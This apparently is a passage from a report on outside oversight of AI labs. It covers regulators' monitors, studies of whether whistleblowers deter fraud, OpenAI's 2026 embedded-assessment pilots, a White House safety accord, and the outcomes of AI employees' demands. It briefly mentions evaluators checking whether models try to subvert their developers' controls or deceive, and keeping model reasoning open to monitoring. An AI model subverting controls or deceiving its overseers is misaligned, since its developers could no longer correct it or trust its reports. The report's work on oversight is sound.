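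A monitor can have more effect when a regulator acts on the findings. In 2014 New York's financial regulator fined Standard Chartered $300 million after a monitor appointed under a 2012 settlement found that the bank's software was failing to detect suspicious payments.

Consultants hired by the banks themselves are less reliable. In 2014, the same regulator made the accounting firm PwC pay $25 million over its work for Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ. At the bank's request, PwC had removed a warning from a report meant for regulators. The warning was about the bank's instructions to delete payment details that would have revealed links to sanctioned countries.

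The Federal Reserve's limit on Wells Fargo's growth relied less on trust in consultants, because the bank kept losing business until the Fed was satisfied.

### Measuring fraud that never happened

Settlements show what a company paid for past fraud. To measure deterrence, researchers also have to estimate how much fraud there would have been without the whistleblower.

In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, the economist Jetson Leder-Luis studied how Medicare spending changed after several large qui tam cases. He compared spending on the kind of care involved in each case with spending on a weighted mix of other care that had followed the same trend before the case. For example, if the mix predicts $100 million of spending and Medicare spends $60 million, he counts $40 million as saved. He estimated that cases with about $1.9 billion in settlements saved Medicare nearly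 $19 billion over five years.

Most of that came from one fraud, in which hospitals inflated their charges to claim extra money for unusually expensive patients. Medicare also tightened its payment rules in 2003, so the lawsuits weren't the only cause. Because Leder-Luis studied large, successful cases, the average suit probably saves much less.

In a 2017 study, Jaron Wilde examined roughly 300 retaliation complaints that employees filed under Sarbanes-Oxley between 2003 and 2010. He compared the accused companies with similar ones that had no complaint. After the complaints, signs of false accounting and aggressive tax avoidance fell at the accused companies relative to the others, and the difference lasted at least two years.

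But employees tend to complain when a company is behaving unusually badly, so some of these companies might have improved anyway. Others may have learned to hide misconduct better.

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) studied the whistleblower rewards in Dodd-Frank, which applied to every public company at once and so left no unaffected group for comparison. But some states already paid whistleblowers who exposed fraud against the state. These laws could cover a company if the state's pension fund held its shares, because false accounts would then cost the state money. Dodd-Frank changed less for the companies already covered. Berger and Lee estimated that, relative to this group, accounting fraud became 12% to 22% less likely at other companies. A 5% risk, for example, would fall to between 3.9% and 4.4%.

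The estimate may understate the full effect because the comparison companies also faced the new rewards. It could also be wrong if the two groups changed after 2010 for other reasons. In addition, researchers can study only frauds that someone detected or that they suspect because of odd figures, and rewards make detection more likely.

Each estimate is uncertain, but three different methods found effects in the same direction, so whistleblowing probably deters some fraud. How much it would deter unsafe conduct at AI labs is unknown. There are too few frontier developers for comparisons like these, and a lab's dangerous shortcuts don't leave billing records.

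### The access OpenAI promised and the access it gave

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he did so after details of the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed the public and Anthropic had announced a similar plan. Within a week, outside experts responded with a letter, backed by Geoffrey Hinton, setting conditions for the evaluators' work (The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026)).

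OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. It wanted assessors to challenge its assumptions and test its safety cases. But *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that labs would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with a limited task:

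- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert their developers' controls (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.
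- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the assessors' access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, so outsiders will have a simple way to check the September promise. It is not allowed to publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, even though a model can do harm before release.

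Apollo is less satisfied. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). In September, Apollo Research had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

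Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That is reasonable for a first attempt, and no law forced OpenAI to let anyone in, but Altman had promised more.

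Employees should not treat an assessor as a confidential channel. OpenAI approves in advance which staff may talk to Apollo. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz notes that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may publicly disclose the refusal.

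### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors who receive everyone's reports. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

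The companies have also agreed that by 31 December 2026, their deadline for hiring auditors, they will announce a timetable for technical safety controls. They will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Stan.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, notes that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) gives the example of a firm that reviews controls it helped to design. Her company sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter standards, but PwC's work for the Japanese bank shows that the problem is real.

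The table compares these arrangements with the reviewer under an integrity agreement. OpenAI says its pilots fulfill the accord, so the last two columns may describe the same people in its case.

| | Integrity-agreement reviewer | OpenAI's assessors | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The company, but the government can demand a replacement | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | The company |
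| Who pays | The company | Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers its computing costs | The company hires them |
| What they can examine | The systems and transactions that the agreement lists | Selected models, records and staff, as OpenAI agrees | Whether safety controls work; the accord sets no minimum access |
| Who gets the findings | The company and the inspector general | The public, with redactions; Transluce's full findings also go to the board's Safety and Security Committee | An independent board committee |
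| If the company obstructs them | Daily penalties and possible exclusion | They can complain to OpenAI's leadership or the committee, and tell the public | No legal penalty under the accord |

OpenAI's assessors have two advantages over the drug industry's reviewers. They will publish reports, and at least one, Transluce, takes no money from the company. But Transluce hopes to do a longer assessment in early 2027, which OpenAI would have to allow, so it still has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

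The larger difference is that, under an integrity agreement, the reviewer's findings reach an official who can punish the company. Neither the pilots nor the accord requires anyone to send findings to a government. A lab could close most of this gap by promising to give its auditor's full report to California's attorney general.

### What became of the employees' demands

The next table lists the main demands AI employees have made and what had happened to each by early December 2026.

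| Demand | Result | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| End exit agreements that threaten vested equity (2024) | Met at OpenAI | A news report, based partly on former employees' accounts |
| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body (2024) | Partly met: internal channels exist, and California requires them at large developers | The "Right to Warn" letter |
| Protection for going public when other routes fail (2024) | Not met in American law | The same letter |
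| Keep OpenAI under its nonprofit's control (2025) | Partly met | Letters and court filings by former employees and others |
| Refuse certain military work (2018 to 2026) | Met at Google in 2018, then refused | Staff letters |
| Government help with tools to slow AI development (July 2026) | Not met: the accord contains no such tools | Rapid advances in AI, then the petition |
| Employee-like access for outside evaluators (October 2026) | Partly met | The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's pledge |
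| Clear rules for talking to outside safety groups (October 2026) | Partly met, for the assessors' pilots | The dismissal of three researchers |
| Keep models' reasoning open to monitoring (October 2026) | Undecided, though Apollo and METR will test the monitoring | Researchers' warnings |

The order of events doesn't prove what caused a change. OpenAI gave up its threat to equity twelve days before the "Right to Warn" letter, so the letter can't have caused that. The news report caused it, but the report would have been much harder to write if former employees had kept quiet. On outside evaluators, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI in October to keep a promise it had made the month before. Their letter may have made the promise harder to drop, though it did not secure the access Altman had described.

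Former employees had more influence over OpenAI's restructuring, because two state attorneys general could act on their arguments and block it. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to take part in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and others soon joined Hinton in an open letter against the plan (Fortune). In May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and said it had talked to the attorneys general of California and Delaware before deciding.

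Companies have responded more quickly than the government to the petition for slower development. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is delaying the start of its next frontier model until at least January 2027 and has added a 14-day wait before staff can use a newly trained frontier model for research. These steps are voluntary, like OpenAI's pauses, and Anthropic can reverse them.

After the protests of 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise less than seven years later, and no outsider could enforce it. Delaware's attorney general obtained written commitments from OpenAI about its safety committee and can act if the company breaks them. Employees who win a concession should ask for a similar written commitment, with a named official who can check that the company is keeping it after those employees have left.
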